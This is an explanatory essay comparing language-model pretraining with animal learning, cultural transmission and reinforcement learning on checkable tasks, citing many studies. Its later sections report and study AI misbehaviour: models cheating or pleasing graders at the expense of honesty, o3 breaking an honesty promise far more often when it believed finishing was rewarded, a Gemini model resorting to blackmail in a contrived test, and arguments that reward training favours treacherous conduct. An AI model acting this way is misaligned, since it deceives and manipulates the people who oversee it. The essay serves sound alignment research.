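| Young finch | One memorised song | Better or worse than recent attempts | Only through long practice |
| Cerebellum | The result of a well-judged movement | Which way to change a particular movement | There is nobody to copy |

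"Unlike any biological signal" is therefore too strong for the separate ingredients. Animals predict, they learn from signed errors, some copy other individuals, and the cerebellum receives quite specific corrections. But no known animal has the combination in the first row, where observing another individual's action directly corrects the learner's own probabilities of doing the same, for every alternative at once. Some animal may still turn out to have it, because neuroscientists can't yet say how a finch's brain stores its tutor's song, let alone how a child's brain learns grammar. The number of authors is another difference, since a finch usually learns from one tutor and a child from a modest number of people it can tell apart.

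It also doesn't follow that pretraining is more like evolution. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro argue in *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (2026) that it is, with human writing as the environment and each change to the weights as a small mutation. But natural selection has nothing like the correction that training calculates for every weight, which is much of what makes pretraining unusual.

Byrnes's central point holds in a slightly weaker form, most clearly for base models. A police officer can listen to recordings of swindlers for years, learn to predict their next line, and never feel any pull to cheat anyone. When a base model learns to predict a swindler's next line, the same change to its weights teaches it to write as a swindler, and the same is true for kind people. Byrnes thinks this is why developers have found it fairly easy to get helpful and honest behaviour from language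 models. For the same reason, he expects much worse behaviour from future AI that learns mainly from reward.

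## Pretraining compared with cultural transmission, 2023 to 2026

Adults learn most of what they know from other people, and genes supply very little of it. A child who grew up alone might learn to find water and avoid thorns, but would have no language, no number system and probably no way of making fire. Knowledge accumulates because each generation keeps much of what earlier ones worked out. Psychologists call this the cultural ratchet, after a tool that turns in only one direction, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) asks whether language models could take part in it.

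Some researchers compare pretraining with cultural transmission because a base model trains on the written part of accumulated human culture. The comparison focuses more on what passes between learners, and how repeated copying changes it, than on a single learner and its inborn drives.

### Pope's distillation argument

Some people who worry about AI expect a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly increase and the methods that kept it safe stop working. They point to human history, in which abilities grew rapidly although brains had hardly changed. Pope's 2023 essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* attributes this growth to culture. In most species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies. Humans pass on some of what they learn, which Pope calls a kind of knowledge distillation from one generation to the next.

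Pope estimates that a brain makes 1.2 billion updates in twenty years. Even if culture passes on only one part in 10,000 of that learning, each generation would inherit the equivalent of 120,000 updates, while natural selection takes a single step. On this account, humans leapt ahead because culture ended an enormous waste of learning. AI developers don't waste learning on that scale, so Pope expects no similar leap from the same cause. He adds that progress could still become very fast if AI systems do AI research or seek out their own training data.

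"Distillation" has a narrower meaning in machine learning, where a student network learns to match all of a teacher network's probabilities. In the wallet example, the student would receive 0.6 for "kept", 0.3 for "returned" and 0.1 for "sold", and the gradient on each score would be the student's probability minus the teacher's. A human pupil hears only the word the teacher chose and has to work out the alternatives from many examples. Pretraining also supplies only the chosen word, so in this respect it is closer to cultural transmission than distillation is.

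Patel took the hunting example he put to Sutton from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Nobody in the Arctic could work out alone how to make the bait, find a seal and prepare the meat without being poisoned, so each generation has to copy its elders before it can improve on their methods. Sutton agreed but called such imitation a small addition to trial and error. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel (2025) replied that accumulating knowledge over generations resembles imitation learning more than reinforcement learning from scratch. He grants that people don't literally predict tokens, but suggests that supervised learning might be to human culture what planes are to birds.

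He also describes next-token prediction as reinforcement learning with one-token episodes, which overlooks how much more an observed token corrects the model than a reward does. Near the end of his reply, he argues more convincingly that evolution produced agents that learn from reward and can choose when to imitate, whereas developers started with a pure imitator and are trying to turn it into an agent by adding rewards.

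### Gopnik's view of models as cultural technologies

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, doubts that language models are agents at all. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) distinguish learning that seeks truth from learning that transmits. A child who experiments with a toy forms a theory of how it works and revises the theory when the toy does something else. Copying a prayer, by contrast, only requires the child to repeat it faithfully, whether or not what it says is true. Culture needs both kinds of learning, because someone has to discover what others copy. In their view, language models only transmit, and belong in the same category as writing, print and libraries.

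In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues also compare large models to markets and bureaucracies. A price summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know, although a market has no mind. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, and people create new beliefs and values, which the technology passes on and rearranges. Cosma Shalizi, one of the co-authors, writes on his website that models are less like minds than like a new form of information retrieval (Shalizi 2025). In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Farrell and Shalizi repeat that it is a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

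If they are right, asking whether a base model has human values is like asking whether a library has them. The comparison fits a base model quite well, since it can continue a sermon or a swindler's letter, but it fits an assistant with access to email much less well, because the assistant can send messages itself.

Pretraining can reward a model for keeping track of what is true, even though it doesn't reward the model for telling the truth. Joshi's small networks computed the true answer even while predicting what a liar would say, and the GPT-4 base model's confidence closely matched how often it was right. The claim by Farrell and his colleagues that models invent facts because they have no conception of truth and falsity therefore looks too strong.

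### Drawing a circle with a teapot

Yiu and her co-authors tested their view by asking people and models to choose a substitute for a missing tool. In one example, someone has to draw a circle without a compass and can choose a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. Only the teapot works, although the ruler is the object people associate with a compass. In a separate imitation task, participants only had to say which object goes best with the compass.

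| | Chose the associated object (imitation) | Chose the object that works (innovation) |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude (2023) | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Guessing would give 33%, so text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, apparently tended to choose objects like the ruler. The weaker models' results support the claim that learning from text favours association over invention, but GPT-4's result supports it much less. GPT-4 scored 9.3 points below the children, a gap of less than two standard errors, and only 42 children took the test. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) point out in *Reasoning about Affordances* that the children scored further below the adults than GPT-4 did below the children, and nobody concludes from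 that gap that children can't innovate.

Gjerde and colleagues wrote 20 new problems, so that models could not have read the answers, and put two misleading objects in each. GPT-4o did worse than adults when it had to name its choice immediately, but when it first considered each object in writing, it scored 85% and the adults 86%. In a second experiment, GPT-4o scored 86% and the adults 88%. GPT-4o explained that a wig could sweep a floor because its hair resembles a broom's bristles, an explanation GPT-3.5 never produced. With nine objects to choose from instead of four, people scored 79% and GPT-4o 71%. Both GPT models missed that a ruler can cut a cucumber, perhaps because few people have written about trying it.

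Yiu and colleagues' second test used a blicket detector, a machine that lights up when certain blocks are on it. Under some rules, it needs two of the right blocks together. Four-year-olds worked out how the machine operated by playing with it. Several language models failed to work this out from descriptions of what the children had done and seen.

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), again including Gopnik, let adults and newer models choose their own tests on a similar machine with four objects. When the machine needed two objects together, GPT-5 identified both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 trials (92%), and adults did so in 34 of 51 (67%). When either object was enough, GPT-5 was right every time and adults 94% of the time. Samiei and colleagues stress that models still trail the best human explorers, but they selected those people for making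 no mistakes, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy. The best people needed fewer tests than GPT-5, about 8.5 compared with 10.4. Other models did much worse, and one version of DeepSeek solved the harder, two-object kind only once in 24 trials.

The result therefore no longer holds for later models on these tasks, at least in comparison with adults, since neither later study tested children. It's less clear that training on text alone was enough. GPT-5 was also trained by reinforcement learning, which Yiu and her co-authors had described as closer to truth-seeking. GPT-4o's wig is better evidence that a model can learn enough from human writing to suggest using an object in a way that its training text probably didn't describe.

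Earlier models seem to have inherited a weakness in causal reasoning from adults, who write nearly all the text that models train on. When working out which objects activate a machine, adults tend to assume that any one of the right objects is enough, while young children more readily consider that it may need two. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 finding that language-model agents shared the adults' bias.

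### Whom people copy, and what they copy

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who developed much of the mathematics of cultural evolution, argued in 1985 that people are more likely to copy the majority, or someone who is successful or admired. Henrich later emphasized prestige. A young hunter can't tell which of the best hunter's habits make him successful, so he copies the man's arrows and perhaps his prayers as well. In a 2012 experiment by Maciej Chudek and colleagues, three- and four-year-olds preferred to learn from whichever of two adults other people had been watching.

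Copying the majority has an exact meaning here. If a share p of people do something and the rest do something else, the share in the next generation in Boyd and Richerson's simplest model is

p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1),

where D is the strength of conformity. With D at zero, the share stays the same. With D above zero, any practice that more than half the people follow becomes more common.

The cross-entropy loss corresponds to D = 0, because the best prediction matches how often people write something, regardless of how admired or successful they are. Each token counts equally, so a prolific spammer has more influence than a great novelist who wrote one short book. The model learns who is admired, because people write about that too, but the loss gives no extra weight to what admired people write.

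Children choose whom to copy partly for themselves, whereas developers make some of these choices for a model. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the Wikipedia text in its dataset about 3.4 times on average, but used less than half of the general web text. RLHF goes further, because contractors' preferences determine which of the model's possible replies become common. Yiu and her co-authors suggest that RLHF may itself be a form of cultural transmission.

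People are less selective about what they copy. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children how to get a reward out of a puzzle box. The demonstrator first poked a stick into a hole in the top, which achieved nothing. When the box was transparent, so that anyone could see the stick touched nothing useful, the chimpanzees mostly skipped that step, but the three- and four-year-olds still copied it. Researchers call this over-imitation. According to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, a 2012 study, adults copy useless actions more faithfully than preschool children do.

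Psychologists disagree about why children copy useless steps. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* (2025) describes one account, that children copy because they want to belong. Derek Lyons and colleagues argued in 2007 that children think the steps are necessary. His team praised children for spotting silly actions, such as tapping a jar with a feather before opening it, but the children still copied similar actions on a new box, even when they thought the experiment was over. In *Social Learning in the Real-World* (2016), Whiten, Allan and colleagues hid a puzzle box among the exhibits at Edinburgh Zoo. Most visitors who saw a stranger open it, including adults, copied every useless step. Nobody had asked them to, so a wish to please the stranger can't easily explain the copying.

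The habit of copying every step can be useful, whatever its cause. Some Amazonian peoples grate, wash, boil and rest bitter cassava for days to remove the cyanide. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste, and someone who stopped there might notice nothing wrong for years. Henrich uses this case to argue that people often do better copying the whole procedure than trusting their own idea of which steps matter.

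Like over-imitation, pretraining copies steps regardless of their purpose, but it also copies failed attempts, which children leave out. In a 1995 study by Andrew Meltzoff, 18-month-olds watched an adult try and fail to pull apart a toy dumbbell. Most of them then pulled it apart, copying what the adult was trying to do. A model trained on a written account of the same scene has a lower loss if it predicts that the adult's fingers will slip again.

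Children can also be slow to become selective about whom they copy. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021) reports that children imitated kind and unkind demonstrators equally until they learned that the task had more than one solution, and then preferred to imitate the kind demonstrator. The pretraining loss gives a base model no such preference, even though its training text describes many alternative solutions.

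### Retelling stories and retraining on model text

Psychologists use transmission chains to study what survives copying. One person reads a story and retells it, the next person retells that version, and so on. In 2023, Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield gave ChatGPT material from five such experiments. Like people, it was more likely to keep content that was negative, threatening, social, consistent with gender stereotypes, or biologically strange, such as a creature that breaks the rules of nature.

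ChatGPT had the story in its prompt, so, unlike people, it wasn't forgetting details. Acerbi and Stubbersfield infer that the kind of content it kept is common in the training data. Post-training may also have contributed, because people rate summaries partly by how interesting they find them. Either way, the model learned to favor the content people favor, though nobody intended to teach it that.

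Small biases of this kind can have large effects. If a threatening detail survives each retelling 90% of the time and a neutral one 80% of the time, then after ten retellings 35% of the threatening details remain, compared with 11% of the neutral ones. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, cite experiments in which even weak shared biases led large groups of strangers to invent much the same categories for unfamiliar things. They say that language models both reflect culture and change it, since people publish what models write.

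Later models then train on some of that writing. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models can degrade if they train only on earlier models' output, which they called model collapse. They trained OPT-125M, a small language model, on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new collection of text, trained the next version on that text, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared first. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval church architecture continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

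Part of the cause is chance. Suppose one passage in 1,000 expresses a minority opinion, and each model trains on 1,000 passages written by the previous model. The probability that none of them contains the opinion is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. In that case, a model that only matches frequencies would never express the opinion, and neither would its successors. Population geneticists call the same process drift when small populations lose rare gene variants.

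A low sampling temperature can make the loss of variety much faster. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds between two continuations, so a view that 60% of writers hold appears in 69% of the model's text. If the next model learns that share exactly and writes at the same temperature, the figure rises to 84%, and to 96% with the model after that. Training that copies without any conformity can therefore produce a strongly conformist culture if developers generate text at a low temperature and train the next model on it. Farrell and his co-authors worry about homogenisation for the related reason that models are most accurate about whatever is most common in their data.

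Keeping the originals helps a great deal. In Shumailov's own experiments, retaining 10% of the human text made the damage much smaller. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed the same year that it matters whether model text replaces the older text or joins it. If each batch replaces the last, the random errors in a view's share add up, and their variance at first grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the batches accumulate, batch number k is only 1/k of the collection, so it adds only 1/k² as much variance. The total can never exceed

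1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6,

or about 1.64 times the variance from the first batch. Gerstgrasser and his co-authors proved a bound with this constant for a simple statistical model, and they found no collapse in small language models when the data accumulated. The result is less reassuring if model text is biased as well as noisy. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues proved in another simplified setting that even a small fixed share of model text can stop larger training sets from helping.

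Developers can also check model-generated text before training on it, as Yunzhen Feng and colleagues proposed in 2024. This works well for calculations and programs, but moral advice has no comparable test, so whoever selects it passes on their own judgement.

### What culture predicts about values

If Yudkowsky's argument from evolution is right, a trained system may develop goals its training never aimed at. If childhood is the better comparison, only a learner with something like human drives should acquire human values. If cultural transmission is the better comparison, a model should acquire the particular norms of the people who wrote its text, including arbitrary and bad ones. For example, a model trained only on text from before 1850 should be able to state when a gentleman had to fight a duel, and should often write about slavery as its defenders did. Neither evolution nor inborn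 drives would explain that much local detail.

Gopnik's objection that models transmit without seeking truth also matters less for some norms than for facts. Which side of the road a country drives on is settled by agreement, whereas the belief that breaking a mirror brings bad luck is false however many people hold it. Much of politeness, and some of what people count as fair, also depends on agreement, so faithful copying is a good way to learn it, though a poor way to find out that an accepted practice is cruel.

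The comparison also predicts slow change that nobody chose. Languages last for centuries, but most people reject at least some of their great-great-grandparents' morals. If each generation of models learns partly from the last, the models' values could drift or become more uniform even if each model seemed to closely match the one before. A developer who compared each model only with its predecessor might not notice.

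Pretraining differs from cultural transmission in what the learner starts with. People have wants before they have a culture, and these partly determine which norms they accept, resent or quietly break. A base model starts with no wants, so culture shapes it more completely than it shapes any child, but the model also has no needs of its own against which to test what it learns. Human groups also enforce their norms. A child who breaks a promise meets an angry friend, and may come to care about promises partly for that reason. A model in pretraining reads about thousands of broken promises and the anger that followed, but nobody gets angry with it, and its loss falls whenever it correctly predicts another broken promise.

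## How far reinforcement learning on checkable tasks moves a model, 2024 to 2026

In pretraining, nothing a model writes has any consequences for it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes this in a narrow way, by having the model attempt a task and a program check whether the attempt worked. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, made this kind of training central to how labs build their models. The check doesn't depend on whether a person would have written the answer, so RLVR could in principle move a model far from human text. Researchers disagree about how far it has moved models' abilities and motives.

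### From a correct answer to a change in the weights

For example, developers give the model a mathematics problem whose answer they know. The model writes several solutions, say, eight, and shows its working in each. A program compares each final answer with the right one and scores the solution 1 or 0. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct solutions and lowers that of the tokens in the others.

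In the most common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), every token in a solution gets the same weight, which is the solution's score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each token in a right solution gets a weight of +1.73 and each token in a wrong one gets −0.58. A correct solution may contain a false start or a pointless remark, and training reinforces those too, because the check doesn't show which tokens helped.

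If all eight solutions fail, every score equals the average, so the attempts don't change the model. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail all eight 99.2% of the time. An untrained network would practically never produce a success to reinforce, so developers start from a pretrained model.

DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning on checkable tasks to a base model without first showing it example solutions. The resulting model, R1-Zero, solved over 70% of the problems on AIME, an American mathematics competition, up from about 16% at the start. During training, its solutions grew much longer and it began to check its own work.

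RLVR often uses little or no KL penalty for drifting from the starting model. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, left the penalty out when they compared six RLVR algorithms, and also tried a version with a penalty coefficient of β = 0.001. With β that small, a one-point difference in reward multiplies relative probabilities by exp(1,000) in the formula for the KL-penalised optimum, so the penalty puts almost no limit on how far the optimum can move from the starting model.

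RLVR now takes up much of the leading labs' computing. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, shows estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute is divided. Pretraining's share falls from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while the share for post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, rises from 5% to 55%. The figures for the last few quarters are projections.

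Compute is a poor guide to how much a model changes, though, because much of it goes into generating attempts at tasks. At Microsoft, according to Lambert, the median attempt at a software engineering task takes 93 minutes and 249 turns. If the final check gives only a pass or a fail, the whole attempt yields at most one bit of information, whereas pretraining provides a correction at every token.

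### More problems solved, or the same ones more often

The dispute about abilities relies heavily on a measure called pass@k. A model makes k attempts at a problem, and the problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model can improve on this measure for small k and get worse for large k. Suppose a test has one easy and one hard problem:

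| | Easy problem, per attempt | Hard problem, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 40% | 1% | 20.5% | 96% |
| After RLVR | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

Yue and colleagues found that models trained with RLVR did better than their base models on a single attempt at mathematics, programming and image-based problems, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its RLVR-trained version did. During another training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

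With hundreds of attempts, a model may reach the right number by a wrong argument. To check for this, the researchers read the solutions to the school mathematics problems that the models solved least often. The base model had reached the right answer on 25 of these, and for 24 of them it had written at least one valid solution. The pattern was the same in programming, where lucky guesses are even less likely because a program has to pass every test. However, the starting models in the programming comparisons had already had some post-training.

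"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes a model better at finding solutions it could already write, and that the base model limits what it can solve. As further evidence, the paper reports that a base model gave high average probabilities to the tokens in solutions written by its RLVR-trained version. That test used only two competition problems, and an average can hide the tokens that matter. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, making one decisive token 100 times as likely lowers the average loss by only about 0.005 nats per token.

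*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report, notes that two other developers' recent base models can solve difficult tasks without examples in the prompt, even when correct solutions are rare. It also says that allowing many attempts is especially informative after a model's reasoning stage. A modern base model may therefore have had much more practice with worked reasoning than GPT-3 did, so its rare successes may not all come from ordinary web text.

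### Getting similar results without training

If RLVR mostly makes a model's probable solutions more probable, the same effect should be possible without changing the weights. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by raising the probability of each whole solution to the fourth power and rescaling.

Lowering the temperature does something similar one token at a time, but can give very different results. Suppose a model begins a solution by factoring 40% of the time and by expanding 60% of the time. Factoring always leads to the same solution, while expanding leads to three different ones, each with an overall probability of 20%. At a temperature of 0.25, the first step is chosen by comparing 0.4⁴ with 0.6⁴, so the model factors only 16% of the time. Karan and Du's method compares 0.4⁴ with three times 0.2⁴, so the model factors 84% of the time. Their method favours a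 first step that leads to one very probable solution over one that leads to several less probable solutions.

Nobody can list every possible solution, so the method approximates the result. The model writes some text, then the software picks a random point and has the model rewrite everything after it. The software tends to keep the version to which the model assigns the higher overall probability, then repeats the process. The table gives the percentage of problems that two models solved. The RLVR versions had been trained only on mathematics.

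| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Karan and Du's method | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, programming | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |

In mathematics, lowering the temperature produced more than half of RLVR's gain. The new method produced about 86% of it but used roughly nine times as many tokens per solution. Karan and Du report a much larger lead over RLVR in programming with a third model, but RLVR had made that model worse at programming.

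In 2025, Constantin Venhoff and colleagues found directions in a base model's internal activity that correspond to steps such as checking a result or going back to an earlier idea. They then steered the model along those directions at the points where a trained reasoning model would take such steps. Steering about 12% of the tokens closed up to 91% of the gap between the two models on mathematics problems. They concluded that base models can already reason in these ways and that later training mostly teaches them when to do it. However, the steered model relied on the reasoning model for this timing, which is a large part of the skill.

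Some of this evidence may reflect Qwen models more than RLVR. Rulin Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21 percentage points on a mathematics test when they rewarded its answers at random, compared with 29 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the training must have brought out something the model already did well. Random rewards mostly failed to improve other families of models.

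### Old steps, new solutions

Longer training has given different results. In a 2025 project called ProRL, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. They kept a KL penalty but periodically reset its reference point to the current model, so the model could still move far from where it started. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the starting model had failed at no matter how many attempts it got. The improvement was largest where the starting model had been weakest. But the starting model had already learned from R1's written reasoning, so ProRL doesn't directly compare RLVR with pretraining alone.

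Lifan Yuan and colleagues controlled more carefully what a model knew beforehand. They invented functions that edit text, gave them meaningless names, and taught a model each one separately. After reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions, the model could also solve problems that combined more than two. Training it to predict the tokens of correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect.

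In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied individual decisions in chess. They trained small language models on records of human games, then on examples of analysis written out as chess moves, and finally by RLVR on puzzles where any wrong move meant no reward. On easy puzzles, RLVR strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes strengthened correct moves that the model had almost never chosen, but it also strengthened some wrong ones. Success on the first attempt rose throughout, while pass@16 stayed flat or fell slightly in the larger models.

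A model's pretraining loss predicted how well it would do after a given amount of RLVR. Shen and colleagues also found that the best share of compute for RLVR rose as total compute grew, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million weights. So better pretraining made RLVR more productive, but beyond some point extra compute helped more when used for RLVR than for further pretraining.

I think the two sides partly disagree because one counts steps and the other counts whole solutions.

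Suppose a proof requires 20 choices and a base model makes each one correctly half the time. It would write the whole proof about once in a million attempts, so even 1,000 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If RLVR raises the success rate for each choice to 95%, the model would write the proof in 36% of attempts. RLVR would thus make a practically unreachable proof achievable by making the model more reliable at steps it could already produce.

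RLVR could not get the model there by training it on that proof, because the model would almost never succeed. Training could start with problems that need two or three of the same choices, which the model solves a quarter or an eighth of the time, and move on to longer ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a June 2026 paper, argues that training in stages can take a model beyond what its base model can do. Short runs on a fixed set of problems, like most of those that Yue and colleagues tested, are the least likely to show such a gain.

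### Small changes to the weights, odd changes to the writing

RLVR seems to change a model's weights surprisingly little. In 2025, Sagnik Mukherjee and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning and found that only 5% to 30% of the weights had measurably changed. Rounding may explain part of this, because developers commonly store weights in a format that keeps only two or three significant digits, which erases very small changes.

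The part of the change that matters may be simpler still. Many of a network's weights form square grids. A 4,096 by 4,096 grid holds 16.8 million numbers. The simplest change to such a grid, called a rank-1 change, is the product of two lists of 4,096 numbers, so 8,192 numbers describe it. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that keeping only the largest rank-1 part of the changes recovered over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. This fits the view that RLVR mostly makes existing skills easier to use. But a simple change can still have large effects on conduct. Steering, which also works along a single direction, made Olmo much less toxic.

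Reinforcement learning also tends to preserve a model's other skills. In 2025, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues proposed an explanation they called RL's Razor, which is that reinforcement learning favours solutions close to the original model. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 3% of the time, by drawing a diagram 1% of the time, and otherwise fails. RLVR rewards both methods. The closest model that always succeeds would use algebra 75% of the time and diagrams 25%, at a KL divergence of ln(1/0.04), or 3.2 nats. Training on a textbook that only uses diagrams pushes the model towards a divergence of 4.6 nats. In their experiments, how much a model forgot depended closely on its divergence from the original model on the new task, and reinforcement learning usually kept that divergence small. Training on written examples constructed to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting,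 so the protection comes from staying close to the original model, and reinforcement learning is one way to do that.

The reasoning that models write before they answer has drifted more visibly. R1-Zero mixed languages within a single solution. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language and found that this slightly lowered accuracy. In 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research reported that o3's reasoning used words such as "overshadow", "disclaim" and "vantage" in ways that were hard to interpret. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training favours reasoning that helps the model reach that answer, whether or not it makes sense to anyone else.

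Karan and Du saw nearly the opposite in their much smaller run. Their RLVR-trained model's solutions clustered in the text to which the base model assigned the highest probability. Experiments at the scale universities can afford may therefore understate how far the largest runs move a model.

### What Byrnes's 99% measures

Byrnes illustrated his 99% estimate with a proof whose probability rose from 10⁻⁵⁰ in an untrained network to 0.1% after pretraining and 30% after RLHF and RLVR. Measured in bits, pretraining accounted for 95% of that rise, and the two later stages supplied the remaining 8.2 bits.

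Pretraining's share depends mostly on where the count begins. An untrained network with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives each token a probability of about 1 in 100,000, so a particular ten-token text has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. A proof of 1,000 tokens would start at 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, and with the same later probabilities, pretraining's share would be 99.95%. Most of the bits from pretraining go towards spelling, grammar and notation, which a wrong proof needs as much as a right one. If the count began with a model that wrote fluent mathematics and found this proof once in a million attempts, the rest of pretraining would supply 10 bits and the later stages 8.2, so pretraining's share would be 55%.

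Byrnes's underlying point holds whatever the percentage is. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes produces, and pretraining determines most of that behaviour. But we can learn little about a model's motives from the number of bits. If an agent goes from cheating on 1% of its programming tasks to cheating on 99%, cheating has become more likely by 6.6 bits, which is less than RLHF and RLVR contribute in Byrnes's example.

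The estimate also assumes that models imitate people, which is becoming less accurate. Lambert describes a method that spread in 2026, in which developers train a separate specialist model for each field, partly by reinforcement learning, and then train one final model to match them all. The final model writes its own answers, and the specialists supply the probabilities it should have given to each token. This is close to DAgger, with other models replacing the human experts who were too expensive to hire for pretraining. DeepSeek V4 and the latest GPT models use versions of this method.

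Models can also pick up behavior from other models this way. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that had been trained on written answers but not with reinforcement learning. It was sometimes confused about the date, and it resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. They traced both habits largely to the model that had written the answers. Deleting some small sets of prompts from the training data did not remove the habits, but having a different model answer those prompts did. A model can therefore acquire a trait by imitation even when the trait does not come directly from human writing.

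### What success selects for

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes expects RLVR to wear away good conduct that a model learned from text. He divides a base model's behaviour into niceness that lasts, niceness that would turn into betrayal given the chance, and everything else, such as grumpy or incoherent replies. Lasting niceness is much more common in human writing than the treacherous kind. RLHF mostly removes the grumpy and incoherent replies and doesn't change the ratio between the two kinds of niceness, because raters can't tell them apart. RLVR, however, rewards success by any means, which he expects to favour the treacherous kind. He bases this partly on general arguments and partly on reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones.

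How quickly this would happen depends on how much ruthlessness helps. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts are ruthless, and these succeed 60% of the time while honest ones succeed 50% of the time. If each round of training multiplies the share of each kind by its success rate, ruthless attempts become the majority after 26 rounds. If better checks reduce the success rate of ruthless attempts to 50.5%, this takes 462 rounds. If ruthless attempts have no advantage, they stay at 1%. If the checks catch enough cheating, they become rarer.

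Byrnes suggests that developers make a model more competent at the expense of its niceness, and that fixing faulty tests would improve this "exchange rate". He doubts that the loss of niceness can reach zero, because a system that secretly gathered money and computers could do almost any job better.

A model's behaviour before reinforcement learning also affects what it learns. Geodesic, a research group that studies models just before heavy reinforcement learning, describes a tendency for training to favour methods the model already uses often. Suppose a model solves a task honestly 30% of the time, by a trick 3% of the time, and otherwise fails. Both methods earn the same reward. Under the simplest learning rule, the score for honest solutions rises ten times as fast, because the model tries them ten times as often. After one full step, honest solutions go from 10 times as common as tricks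 to 12 times. The KL-penalised optimum would leave that ratio unchanged. So if pretraining makes honest methods common, reinforcement learning can entrench them, as long as they work about as well as the alternatives.

### Pleasing the grader

Sam Marks used the example of a thumbs-up button to ask whether an AI would come to value people's happiness or the button press that went with it in training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested a similar question on versions of OpenAI's o3. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, where the grader is whatever process scores its output.

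A model that acts to satisfy its grader and one that acts to carry out its developers' intentions behave identically as long as the grader and developers agree. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents to give them opposite beliefs, then gave both copies the same tasks. One set of documents described OpenAI's leadership as valuing honesty and the grader as rewarding task completion, while the other described the reverse. The researchers didn't state the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise that as a test.

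In one programming task, the model had promised to be honest but could complete the work only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise at two points in a single training run.

| Point in the run | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

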